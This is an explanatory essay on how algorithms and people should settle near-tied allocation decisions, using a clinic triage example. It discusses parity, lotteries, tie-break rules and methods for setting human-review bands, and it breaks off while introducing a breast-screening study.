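In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and request human input when they reach one. Chang argues that banning machines from making decisions would be unenforceable, and that banks and social media companies already let algorithms decide. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in which Chang criticised the usual way of handling several goals at once, where developers give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. Chang objected that this method still forces every option to be ranked as better than, worse than or equal to each other option.

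A machine could be trained to predict which option a person would commit to. By Cheng's account, Chang argues that the person is still needed because a prediction does not create the new reason that a commitment would, so the machine's values will differ from the person's unless the person actually commits. In a 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, Chang compared such machines to well-meaning parents who choose a child's career. The career may be no worse than the alternatives, but the child has not chosen it.

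Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes are trying to build systems along these lines in a project called the Parity Model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists it among its grants for research on the wider social effects of AI. The call for applications, C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, offered seed grants of £200,000 for 12 months. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes one part of the project, a recruitment system that would apply an employer's criteria to the candidates and flag any hard choice. The hiring committee would then say which values mattered most, and its answer would shape that appointment and the algorithm's later decisions. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with hard choices in their own lives.

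Oxford's Faculty of Law describes this as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. Its account describes aims and prototypes but includes no test results, so it gives no evidence yet on how often such a system would find hard choices or how many easy ones it would flag by mistake.

### Why a small gap does not reveal parity

Under the near-tie rule, the clinic would send Maria and Tom to the specialist only if their scores were close. Suppose the clinic rates need and benefit from 0 to 100, and the score is

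score = *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × benefit,

where *w* is the weight on need. Maria has 90 for need and 50 for benefit. Tom has 55 for need and 80 for benefit.

| Weight on need | Maria's score | Tom's score | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62.0 | 72.5 | Tom by 10.5 |
| 0.4 | 66.0 | 70.0 | Tom by 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.0 | 67.5 | Maria by 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 78.0 | 62.5 | Maria by 15.5 |

If the clinic counts gaps of up to 3 points as near ties, Maria and Tom are a near tie only when the weight on need is between about 0.42 and 0.51. With any other weight, the algorithm decides between them as though the case were clear. The rows differ only in how the designers weigh need against benefit, and the specialist may never learn that the designers made this judgment.

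The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose two patients both score 60 for benefit, but one scores 80 for need and the other 81. They nearly tie however benefit and need are weighted, and the difference could easily be measurement error, but no values conflict. The specialist would only have to find out whether one patient is really in greater need, and could justifiably toss a coin if that wasn't clear from the letters.

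The conflict is even harder to see in the clinic's original score, the chance that a patient needs an urgent appointment. Somebody had to define "needs an urgent appointment" before training the algorithm, and a definition based on pain would favour Maria, while one based on preventable damage would favour Tom. Patients who score 71 and 45 could be on a par by a broader standard.

A wider band would catch more hard choices, but no width makes the band match parity. Suppose Maria would still be on a par with Tom after two small improvements in a row. A clinic with a 3-point band counts all three versions of Maria as tied with Tom only if each scores within 3 points of him. The three versions then span at most 6 points, so at least one of the improvements is worth 3 points or less. The clinic would therefore also have to treat as tied two patients who were alike except that treatment would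 help one of them more, even though choosing between them doesn't require a specialist.

### Looking for disagreement between weights

Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that the standard methods for pursuing several goals at once, known as multi-objective optimisation, cannot identify hard choices. One of the two main methods, scalarised optimisation, combines the goals into one number, as the clinic's formula does. If two options have different scores, one ranks higher. If they have the same score, the smallest improvement to either breaks the tie. The method therefore cannot represent a case in which premises 1 to 3 of the small-improvement argument are all true.

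Pareto optimisation keeps the goals separate. It discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It keeps both Maria and Tom, and still does if Maria's benefit rises from 50 to 51, which makes it look more promising. But it also keeps both Maria and a patient with 91 for need and 5 for benefit, although one extra point of need hardly makes up for 45 fewer points of benefit. Pareto optimisation cannot separate this easy choice from the hard one between Maria and Tom. Conflicts also quickly become more common as criteria are added. If the criteria are unrelated to each other, two criteria put half of all pairs in conflict, and five put about 94% in conflict. A clinic that sent every conflict to the specialist would save very little of the specialist's time.

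Wang recommends using an ensemble, a group of models that judge the same options, and treating disagreement among them as the sign of a hard choice. The clinic could build a simple version by scoring each pair of patients five times, with weights on need of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Tom wins with the first two weights and Maria with the other three, so the software flags the pair. Raising Maria's benefit to 51 leaves this split unchanged, even though her score is now higher than before at every weight. The patient with 91 for need and 5 for benefit loses to Maria at all five weights. In these cases, the ensemble gives the answers that a believer in parity would want.

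Whoever sets the range of weights decides which choices count as hard. With weights from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, Maria would always rank first and the software would flag nothing. The clinic should also keep the medical predictions fixed while it varies the weights, so that it doesn't mistake errors in the predictions for a conflict of values.

An ensemble cannot show that a flagged pair is on a par, because the software would flag the same pairs under two other explanations. "Stronger claim" may be merely vague, so that each weight in the range is one acceptable way to make it precise, or there may be one correct weight that nobody knows. Which explanation is right hardly matters for finding the cases, but it affects whether a person has to settle them.

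Past decisions are no better guide to whether two options are on a par. As Villiger points out, someone for whom tennis and football are on a par may commit to tennis and keep choosing it, just like someone who always preferred it, or may drift between the two, like someone who is indifferent. An algorithm trained on a specialist's old decisions could therefore learn that patients like Maria have stronger claims, when the specialist had only committed to helping them. Villiger suggests programming systems to look directly for signs of parity, such as values that differ in kind, with neither option better on all of them.

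### Is there a hard limit on AI?

Goodman concludes that hard choices limit what AI can do, and that better technology cannot remove this limit. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about an outcome to a single number. A single number cannot rank options that are on a par, so AI cannot resolve the choice between them. Goodman's main example is fairness. Goodman cites a survey that found more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and other researchers have proved that some of the most attractive ones generally cannot all hold at once. In Goodman's view, several of these definitions are on a par, and only people can commit to one.

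The premise about single numbers supports a narrower conclusion, because a program can compare two options on several measures and return "on a par", as the ensemble nearly does. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) are more optimistic than Goodman for this reason. They hold that algorithms can compare unlike things if the comparison has a shared standard and allows parity as a result.

The remaining limit concerns commitment. Kozlovski accepts that a program could easily choose Maria, but thinks that people who let it do so would give up the power to shape who they are. Wang knows of no technique that would let a machine resolve a hard choice by deliberating and changing its own goals. AI may still help people before they commit. Villiger thinks that a person can talk the options through with a chatbot, and can even adopt a reason it produced, provided the person recognises it as a reason and endorses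 it. The clinic's software could set out the reasons for choosing Maria or Tom, but a specialist who simply accepted its recommendation would not be committing to anything.

### Committing on behalf of strangers

These arguments are most persuasive when people choose for themselves. A student who commits to philosophy becomes a certain kind of person and lives with the result, but when the specialist commits to helping the worst off, it is Tom who lives with the result. Chang describes commitment as something people do alone, without needing anyone else's agreement, to create reasons for themselves. It is unclear why such a reason should count against Tom, who has committed to nothing.

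A supporter of Chang's view could answer that the specialist acts for an institution, and that institutions can commit too. Kozlovski writes about companies and whole societies making such commitments, including to the worst off. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) similarly apply parity to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which makes weighing the options a political matter. Applying parity to groups suits triage better than applying it to individuals. But it gives the right to decide to whoever can speak for the patients and the public, such as a health authority that has consulted them, and a specialist doesn't gain that right just by being on duty.

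Case-by-case commitments also threaten equal treatment. Suppose one specialist commits to need on Monday and gives Maria the appointment. On Thursday, a colleague faces two patients exactly like Maria and Tom, commits to benefit, and chooses the one like Tom. On Chang's account, both specialists may have chosen rationally, because different people can commit to different things. Even a single specialist could make both choices, since a commitment does not bind anyone in future and can lapse a moment later. Goodman calls inconsistency "a mark of agency". That freedom may be worth having when choosing a career, but Tom could fairly complain that he lost the appointment because of who read the letters that day.

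The clinic could meet both objections by having an accountable body commit once, in public, to how much need and benefit should count. The algorithm could then apply those weights to every patient like Maria or Tom, whether their scores were 1 point apart or 15, and the specialist would have no special right to overturn the result. The Parity Model's recruitment system would do something similar if the committee's answer also applied to later candidates.

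Some cases would still need a person, because the people who set a policy cannot foresee every value that might matter. For example, Tom might be the only carer for a disabled child when the policy covers only need and benefit. A specialist who noticed this in the letter could send the question back to those who set the policy. If the appointment could not wait, the specialist would have to decide, and could record the reason so that the next patient in Tom's position got the same answer.

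## Lotteries, fixed tie-breaks and following the score

A clinic that would rather not send near ties to a specialist can settle them in three other ways. It can follow the score, giving the last appointment to a patient who scored 71 over one who scored 70. It can apply a tie-break chosen in advance, such as putting the younger patient first. Or it can draw lots.

### Following the score

The simplest argument for following the score is that choosing the person with the higher score has the greater expected benefit, even when the difference is small. Frank Schmidt made this argument against score banding. By following the score, the clinic gains that small benefit every week without taking up anyone's time.

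Consistency is another argument for following the score. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, point out that a committee can depart from its own guidelines without noticing. For example, members may give too much weight to predicted survival even if the guidelines put urgency first. A program that gives urgency a weight of 70% is less likely to make this mistake. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, nine senior physicians assessed 40 written cases for intensive care. Their algorithm-based priorities agreed more than their intuitive ones did, although typical agreement was still only 64%.

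Following the score is also quick, which matters more for a ventilator than for a clinic appointment, and it gives nobody a chance to play favourites. Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, asked people to give €8 to one stranger and €2 to another, knowing only the strangers' answers to five political questions. When one stranger's answers were closer to the decider's own, that stranger got the €8 in 25 of 28 cases (89%). Letting everyone in the group see the answers didn't reduce this favouritism (30 of 32 cases). Yet the deciders rated this way of choosing as much less fair than a random draw, and most handed the choice to a random device when they could do so for free.

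A specialist reading referral letters has better information than these deciders had. But when the letters don't separate two patients, something irrelevant may.

The main weakness of following the score is that its errors are consistent. If the algorithm scores patients from one practice 2 points too low because the practice writes short letters, those patients will repeatedly lose near ties they should have won.

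### The fairness argument for lotteries

Jain and colleagues argue that institutions using machine learning to allocate scarce goods should often hold lotteries. Their argument has four main premises:

1. More people have a claim to the good than can receive it.
2. Fairness requires giving everyone with a claim some chance, and giving people with stronger claims a greater chance.
3. Scores measure claims with error, so an institution that always follows them commits itself to those errors.
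4. When several institutions use similar scores, or one decision affects the next, the same people lose repeatedly.

The second premise comes from the philosopher John Broome's 1990 account of fairness. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it, perhaps because they need or deserve it. Claims differ from benefits. Once a hospital has worked out which transplant would do the most good, the patient who missed out has no further bearing on the calculation of benefits, but still has a claim to the kidney. Claims also differ from rights, which determine what must be done without any comparison between people.

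Broome thinks that if two people have equal claims to one kidney, it is unfair simply to give it to one of them. A lottery gives the loser a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney. He then argues that if equal claims call for equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should get some chance too. This second argument applies to the patient with the score of 70.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger while another patient died for lack of it. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims win outright, the weakest get nothing, and only a band of cases near the cut-off enters the draw. This avoids Hooker's result, but any band has limits, and a patient just below this one gets no chance, which is what Broome found implausible.

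*One and done?* raises a different worry, that lotteries are the least unfair method only when everyone in them is equally deserving. Without agreement on that, a lottery merely hides a difficult choice. If the clinic tossed a coin for Maria and Tom, for example, it would never have to decide how much need should count against benefit. Weighting the lottery partly solves this, since the claims no longer have to be equal, but someone still has to decide how unequal they are.

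The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a calibrated 71 is a better bet than a calibrated 70 however uncertain both are. Uncertainty alone therefore gives the clinic no reason to draw lots, but it does mean that the clinic loses little by ignoring a small gap in scores for the sake of fairness. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people. They supposed that a job programme had room for a quarter of them and was meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Selection by score was right about 63% of the time. Drawing lots for half of the places, among the people closest to the cut-off, lowered this rate by only 0.8%.

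The fourth premise is most persuasive in hiring, where people apply to many employers. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools, so an applicant whom one tool underrates may be rejected everywhere. Suppose three clinics with 20 appointments each used the same software, and a patient came 21st at all three. If the clinics followed the score, all three would refuse the patient. If each drew lots between its 20th and 21st patients, the chance of three refusals would be about one in eight. The number of appointments would stay the same, but the refusals would be spread among more people. In the researchers' simulations with more than two decision-makers, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit cut the share of people refused everywhere by more than 20%. A patient referred to only one clinic gains much less from drawing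 lots.

Jain and colleagues don't accept the inconsistency of human reviewers as a substitute for this randomness, because people's biases often concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalised groups.

### A weighted lottery for the clinic's last place

The simplest weighted lottery gives each patient a chance in proportion to their score:

chance of winning = patient's score ÷ total of the scores in the draw.

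For the 20th and 21st patients, the total is 141. The software picks a whole number from 1 to 141 and gives the appointment to the 20th patient if the number is 71 or less. That patient's chance is 50.4%, and the 21st patient's is 49.6%. On average, the winner has a 70.5% chance of needing the appointment, compared with 71% if the clinic follows the score. In every 200 draws, the lottery gives about one fewer appointment to a patient who needs it.

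The average winner's chance of needing the appointment falls quickly as the gap between the scores widens. If the second patient had scored 30, they would still win 30% of the time, and that average would fall to about 59%. A clinic that uses these weights has to restrict the draw to near ties.

The clinic could instead weight the draw by the probability that each patient has the higher true score, which gives the 20th patient a 59% chance and the 21st a 41% chance. A patient who scored 30 would have practically no chance against one who scored 71, so the clinic could meet Hooker's objection without a sharp cutoff. But these weights reflect doubt about whose claim is stronger, and Broome wanted weaker claims to count even when there is no doubt.

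Jain and colleagues tried a similar method, retraining a model 11 times on different samples of the data. People whom every version selected got places outright. A lottery allocated the remaining places, weighting each person by the share of versions that selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places and lowered the success rate from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size among the people closest to the cut-off lowered it to 63.7%, so disagreement between models was a better guide to whom to randomise.

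### The Swiss lottery for research grants

The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a lottery for junior fellowship proposals near its funding line, the point where the money runs out. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for deciding which proposals should enter the lottery.

Their starting point is that reviewers often disagree. When two Finnish panels assessed the same proposals, their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The panels' discussions did not make the scores more consistent. Other research suggests that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences reliably.

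The method has four steps:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6, and a statistical model estimates its quality, allowing for members who are unusually strict or generous.
2. The model calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the other proposals is better. If the clinic's 20th and 21st patients were the only two in the ranking, their expected ranks would be 1.41 and 1.59, instead of 1 and 2.
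3. The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
4. Each proposal has a range that contains its true rank with 50% probability. Proposals whose range crosses the line go into the lottery. The funder accepts those clearly above it and rejects those clearly below.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the scores from February 2020. Researchers had submitted 181 proposals, of which 79 reached panel discussion, and there was money for 32. Three of the five panels needed no lottery. In each of the other two, medicine and STEM, four proposals would have competed for two fellowships. The lottery would have involved 8 proposals, about 10% of those discussed and 4% of those submitted. These shares depend heavily on the 50% range, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice to keep the lottery small. A 95% range would have put more proposals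 in the lottery.

This reverses the near-tie rule, because people do the scoring and a lottery settles the close calls. It suits a funder whose panel has already read the proposals and would learn little more by discussing them. Heyard and colleagues add that long discussions of middling proposals increase the risk of bias. The clinic's specialist hasn't yet read the letters, so the clinic could ask the specialist first and draw lots only between patients the specialist can't separate.

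### Tie-breaks for ventilators

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals feared that they would run out of ventilators. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State During the Coronavirus Disease* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found 26 states with public guidelines for allocating ventilators to adults. Most ranked patients with a version of the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing. The table shows the first tie-breakers in these guidelines, and some states listed more than one.

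| Tie-break | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Younger patient first | 6 |
| First come, first served | 5 |
| Lottery | 4 |
| Several medical factors in order of importance | 4 |
| Health care or other key workers first | 2 |
| Better long-term prognosis | 1 |
| None given | 10 |

A fixed tie-break has advantages. The public can debate it before anyone knows who will benefit, a nurse can apply it in seconds, and it can serve a purpose that the score leaves out. Supporters of putting younger patients first say these patients have lived fewer years. Putting health workers first could save other patients, though critics reply that a worker ill enough to need a ventilator may not recover in time to help.

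First come, first served is less neutral than a lottery because, as *Systemising triage* explains, arrival time depends on how near people live to a hospital and how easily they can travel. New York rejected it for a similar reason, according to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. New York's 2015 guidelines instead called for a random draw, such as a lottery, whenever a ventilator became free and clinical evidence did not distinguish between the eligible adults.

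Under the guidelines, who gets a ventilator can depend on the tie-break. If a 60-year-old reached hospital an hour before a 40-year-old and the two had the same score, the 60-year-old would get the ventilator in Indiana, the 40-year-old would get it in Massachusetts, and they would have equal chances in New York.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with each other. Software looks for the set of trades that allows the most transplants. Several sets may tie for the most, and the standard algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily.

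In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) replaced that arbitrary choice with one based on a survey. They asked 100 people online which facts about patients should affect their priority. The most popular answers were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then described eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in every possible pair.

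The researchers turned these choices into weights with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that a person prefers A to B = A's weight ÷ (A's weight + B's weight).

The most popular patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, had a weight of 1. An otherwise identical patient with a history of skin cancer had a weight of 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the first over the second. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer had a weight of 0.003.

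The software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the set of that size with the highest total weight. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties because they hadn't asked whether people would save, say, two favoured patients instead of three less favoured ones.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the tie-break. Without it, all eight types of patient were about equally likely to find a match, but with it the most popular type found one nearly twice as often as the least popular. Most of the change affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. Making the weights almost equal, from 0.993 to 1, while keeping their order barely changed the results.

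A tie-break can therefore greatly affect who gets transplants without changing how many are done. It favours the same kinds of people every time, so it can produce the repeated exclusion that lotteries are meant to reduce. Freedman and colleagues present their weights only as a demonstration, and say a real exchange should consult patients, donors, surgeons and others before choosing weights.

### What people accept

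Many people who see a tie still refuse to toss a coin. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, described two crash victims who needed the only free intensive care unit: a young man who had caused the crash and an older woman with fewer years left to live. Of the students asked to judge the arguments, 59% thought both sides were equally strong. Of those asked what to do, only 17% chose a coin toss. In a version about a kidney, the figures were 53% and 26%. The students may have shared Chang's view that a coin toss treats the two people as interchangeable, or wanted someone to take responsibility.

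Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, showed 2,296 people 19 pairs of patients who had the same prognosis but differed in one respect, such as age or having young children. For each pair, participants could choose a patient or a random draw, and they turned down the draw about half the time. When they did, 74% of their choices went to the patient the researchers had expected them to favour. The participants weren't doctors, but the result suggests a person given a tie may settle it with a preference that a triage policy would not allow.

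People dislike lotteries partly because they are visibly random. In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2022) had online workers vote on whether to award a bonus to half of their group by lottery or by another procedure that was just as unpredictable. When the alternative looked like a test of merit, such as rock-paper-scissors or guessing which paintings a researcher liked, 61% of voters preferred it to the lottery, compared with 43% when it was plainly arbitrary. A human review that does no better than chance could be popular for the same reason.

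Expert judgement is more popular than a lottery. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 vaccines. Half rated a lottery, and the other half a committee of doctors who would pick the nurses likely to benefit most. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for the lottery and 61 for the committee, and the committee scored higher in every country. But the question didn't say that the nurses were tied, so people may have preferred the committee because they expected it to find real differences between the nurses.

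People can also support the use of algorithms. Of the 172 British people whom Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed, 69% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than people, but 73% thought it less likely to consider the nuances of a case. The questions were about allocation in general, so respondents might have wanted a human to decide close calls.

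Support for lotteries may depend on how an institution introduces them. The British Psychological Society reports on nine studies in which people who lost a coin toss thought it less fair if someone else had tossed the coin. Discussion can also change people's minds about lotteries. Most of the 20 public consultations reviewed by Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier (2023), in *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols*, were surveys, and the public most often favoured youth as a tie-break. In *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens*, participants in a longer process generally accepted a lottery as a last resort. One had been completely against it a week earlier, but came to think a lottery might be fairest because it ignored social factors and gave everyone the same chance.

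## Setting the width of the handoff band

The clinic has to decide which cases count as near ties before a specialist or a lottery can settle them. The example so far has assumed a handoff band from 68 to 73. A clinic could justify a width by the size of the errors in its scores, the harm from mistakes and the burden of reviews, the value of a review at each gap, or the time its reviewers have.

To compare the results, suppose this week's 100 scores fall as follows.

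| Score | Letters |
|---|---|
| 90–100 | 2 |
| 79–89 | 8 |
| 75–78 | 4 |
| 74 | 2 |
| 71–73 | 4 |
| 68–70 | 4 |
| 67 | 2 |
| 63–66 | 7 |
| 37–62 | 37 |
| 0–36 | 30 |

The 20 appointments run out between 71 and 70, so the bands below start from a cut-off of 70.5.

### A multiple of the standard error

The simplest method extends the band a fixed number of standard errors on either side of the cut-off. The standard error of the difference between two of the clinic's scores is about 4.24 points. A band of one standard error on either side runs from 67 to 74 and contains 12 letters. The conventional 95% range uses 1.96 standard errors, so the band runs from 63 to 78 and contains 23 letters. A 50% range, like the one in the Swiss grant lottery, uses 0.67 standard errors, so the band runs from 68 to 73 and contains eight letters.

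The statistics don't determine which multiple is right. The 95% convention comes from research, where it limits how often scientists announce a difference that isn't there, and a clinic that has to fill 20 places has no particular reason to adopt it. The method also ignores the reviewer's accuracy, so a clinic whose specialist guessed would get the same band as one whose specialist was nearly always right.

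### Chow's rule

Chow's rule compares the algorithm's risk of error with the cost of handing a case over. In its simplest form, both kinds of error are equally bad and a handover costs *c*, measured in errors. If *p* is the probability that the right answer is yes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as:

- answer yes if *p* is above 1 − *c*
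- answer no if *p* is below *c*
- hand the case over if *p* is anywhere from *c* to 1 − *c*.

The algorithm's chance of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the middle range contains the cases where leaving the decision to the algorithm does more harm, on average, than handing it over. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 15% of the time and the time spent on each review counts as 0.05 errors. Then *c* is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and cases go to the reviewer when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.80.

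That band is centred on 50%, but the clinic's cut-off is about 70%. An appointment for one patient displaces another who has about a 70% chance of needing it, so an unnecessary appointment has to count 7/3 times as much as a missed urgent patient. With weights of 1.4 and 0.6, which average 1, the same comparison gives a band from 37% to 89% that contains 68 of the 100 letters. The band extends further below the cut-off than above it because the expected loss from the algorithm's decision falls more slowly on that side.

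The width of the band depends mostly on the reviewer's error rate. If the specialist is wrong about 40% of these patients, the band shrinks to 67–73 and holds ten letters. A clinic could easily underestimate the error rate by taking the 15% from the specialist's record on all letters, most of which are easier than the near ties.

The rule also depends on good probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that it needs exact ones, which are impossible to get in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain large errors, and that separate thresholds for each possible answer can help. But errors in the probabilities matter only when they move a case across an edge of the band.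 With *c* at 0.20, for example, the algorithm decides the case whether a patient's probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### The gap at which review stops paying

A value-based band ends where the value of a review equals its cost. If the specialist's opinion typically shifts the estimated gap by 4 points (*s* = 4) and a review costs 0.5 points, the two are equal at a gap of about 3.1 points. The band then runs from 68 to 73 and contains eight letters.

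At 0.5 points per letter, the clinic would have the specialist read 200 letters to get one more appointment to a patient who needed it. That is about 17 hours of work at five minutes a letter. Managers may find this easier to judge than a multiple of a standard error.

The width is very sensitive to *s*. When *s* is 2, the band extends only 0.7 points on either side of the cut-off and includes only the 20th and 21st patients. When *s* is 12, it extends about 16 points. If *s* is below 1.25, even an exact tie isn't worth a review.

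Chow's rule and the value-based method both weigh benefits against costs, yet one gave 68 letters and the other eight, mainly because they assume different reviewers. If a specialist is right about 85% of both urgent and non-urgent patients, a "yes" raises a patient's chance of needing an appointment from 70% to 93%, and a "no" lowers it to 29%. That corresponds to an *s* of about 31 points. The clinic should find out which of these reviewers it has before choosing between the two formulas.

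### The reviewer's time

A capacity-based band contains as many of the cases closest to the cut-off as the reviewer has time for. If the specialist has 20 minutes a week and each letter takes five, the band holds four letters, those of the 19th to 22nd patients. The clinic doesn't have to estimate any costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* takes a similar approach, limiting the share of cases that the algorithm may decline to decide.

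Muric and Minton explain that taking the closest cases first is the best policy when the reviewer is perfect and the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible. A perfect reviewer removes the algorithm's whole chance of error, which is greatest at 50%, so the reviewer should start there and work outwards. The result is a double threshold, with one cut-off on each side of 50%.

Muric and Minton tested pairs of thresholds on 10,000 simulated cases, using a measure called F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect system scores 1. With 20% of cases going to review, the best pair reached about 0.93, and reviewing more cases raised F1 by less and less. On scores from a working system that matches records about the same person or thing, the best pair reached more than 0.985 with under 3% reviewed. They had no correct answers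 for those records, so the second figure is an estimate that assumes the scores are calibrated and the reviewers never err.

The aim affects the band's position as well as its width. The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 50%. Muric and Minton's main formula is a poor choice for the clinic because it counts only true positives, and software could maximise that count without any reviewers by answering yes to everyone. Muric and Minton note that users can count all correct decisions instead, which a clinic with limited appointments should do.

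Capacity also affects how many cases to flag when people don't always respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people whose need for a service ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The service has 20 places, and everyone who asks for one has an equal chance of getting it. Of the people the software flags, 60% ask, as do 10% of the others. Flagging the top 20 produces exactly 20 requests, and the people served have a total need of 14.0. Flagging the top 30 raises the total to 14.2, because the additional flagged people displace some people with less need who asked without being flagged. Flagging the top 40 lowers it back to 14.0.

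Chan and colleagues proved that, in large systems of this kind, the best number of people to flag is either the number that fills the places or the number that maximizes the average need of those served, whichever is larger. In a simulation based on records from eight New York hospitals, using fixed thresholds identified up to 40% fewer patients developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, than using the best threshold. The method is for choosing whom to flag, not for identifying near-tied cases, but the clinic faces a similar problem if its specialist skips some letters. If the specialist reads only 60% of the letters the software sends, the software has to send about 13 to get eight read.

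### Four to 68 letters

| Basis for the width | Scores in the band | Letters to read |
|---|---|---|
| Time for four letters | 69–72 | 4 |
| Value of review, *s* = 4, cost of 0.5 points | 68–73 | 8 |
| 0.67 standard errors | 68–73 | 8 |
| Chow's rule, reviewer wrong 40% of the time | 67–73 | 10 |
| 1 standard error | 67–74 | 12 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 63–78 | 23 |
| Chow's rule, reviewer wrong 15% of the time | 37–89 | 68 |

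The middle rows agree partly by luck, and a different *s* or review cost would make them disagree. The clinic would probably do best to estimate the value of reviewing each letter and treat the specialist's time as a limit. The specialist reads the letters most worth reviewing first and stops when the next one isn't worth reading or the time is up. If time runs out after four letters when eight were worth reading, the clinic has a reason to give the specialist more time.

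The standard error is most useful when the clinic knows little about its reviewer. It shows which score differences are too small to rank two cases reliably, but not whether anyone else could rank those cases better.

### Crowding around the cut-off

The number of letters in a band depends on its width and on how many scores lie near the cut-off. The clinic has about 1.3 letters per point on the scale around 70, so a band covering six scores holds eight. The same band might be empty at a clinic whose algorithm scored most patients below 10 or above 90, and might hold half the week's letters at one whose algorithm scored most patients between 65 and 75. Muric and Minton's record-matching system needed so little review because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

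Less informative algorithms tend to give patients scores that are close together. In the extreme case, an algorithm with no information about individual patients can be calibrated only by giving everyone the average. If 45% of patients need urgent appointments, everyone scores 45. If the cut-off depends on the number of appointments available, every patient is tied. But if the cut-off is fixed at 70, no score is near it, and the software sends no cases to the specialist. A low handoff rate therefore doesn't prove that an algorithm is good.

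The number of letters in the band also changes from week to week. If letters arrive independently and the band holds eight a week on average, it will usually hold between 3 and 14. A specialist with time for eight would have too many in about two weeks out of five. The clinic can narrow the band in those weeks, but then whether a patient who scores 68 gets a human reading depends on how busy the week is.

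### Near ties between urgency levels

When an algorithm sorts patients into levels of urgency, the gap is the difference in probability between the two most likely levels. *CRS-Triage*, a system for emergency departments by Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses this gap as one of seven inputs to a confidence score. The others reflect how complete the patient's recorded facts are, how reliable the written complaint seems, how certain the model is from each source alone and from both together, and whether the two sources point to the same level. The system decides a case if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise hands it to a person.

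The researchers tested it on two sets of past emergency visits. In the larger set, of 418,100 visits, the model under-triaged 9.6% of patients (rated them less urgent than they were) when it decided every case. When it handed over the 20% of cases it was least confident about, it under-triaged 4.7% of the remaining patients. The researchers also used a penalty that counted under-triage three times as heavily as over-triage. At the same 20% handover rate, choosing cases only by the probability of the most likely level resulted in a penalty about 50% higher (0.315 instead of 0.208). In the smaller set, the penalties were 0.365 and 0.247.

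This is good evidence that missing and conflicting information can help identify cases for review. It is weaker evidence about the margin, because Qiang and colleagues didn't test the margin alone or report results without it. They also measured errors only among the cases the model kept, so the results don't show whether nurses would have done better on the rest.

### Two thresholds in German breast screening

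The largest test of a double threshold has been in breast screening. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms separately, and if either radiologist finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses whether to recall her for more tests. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed letting software decide the cases it could classify with high certainty and referring the rest to a radiologist.

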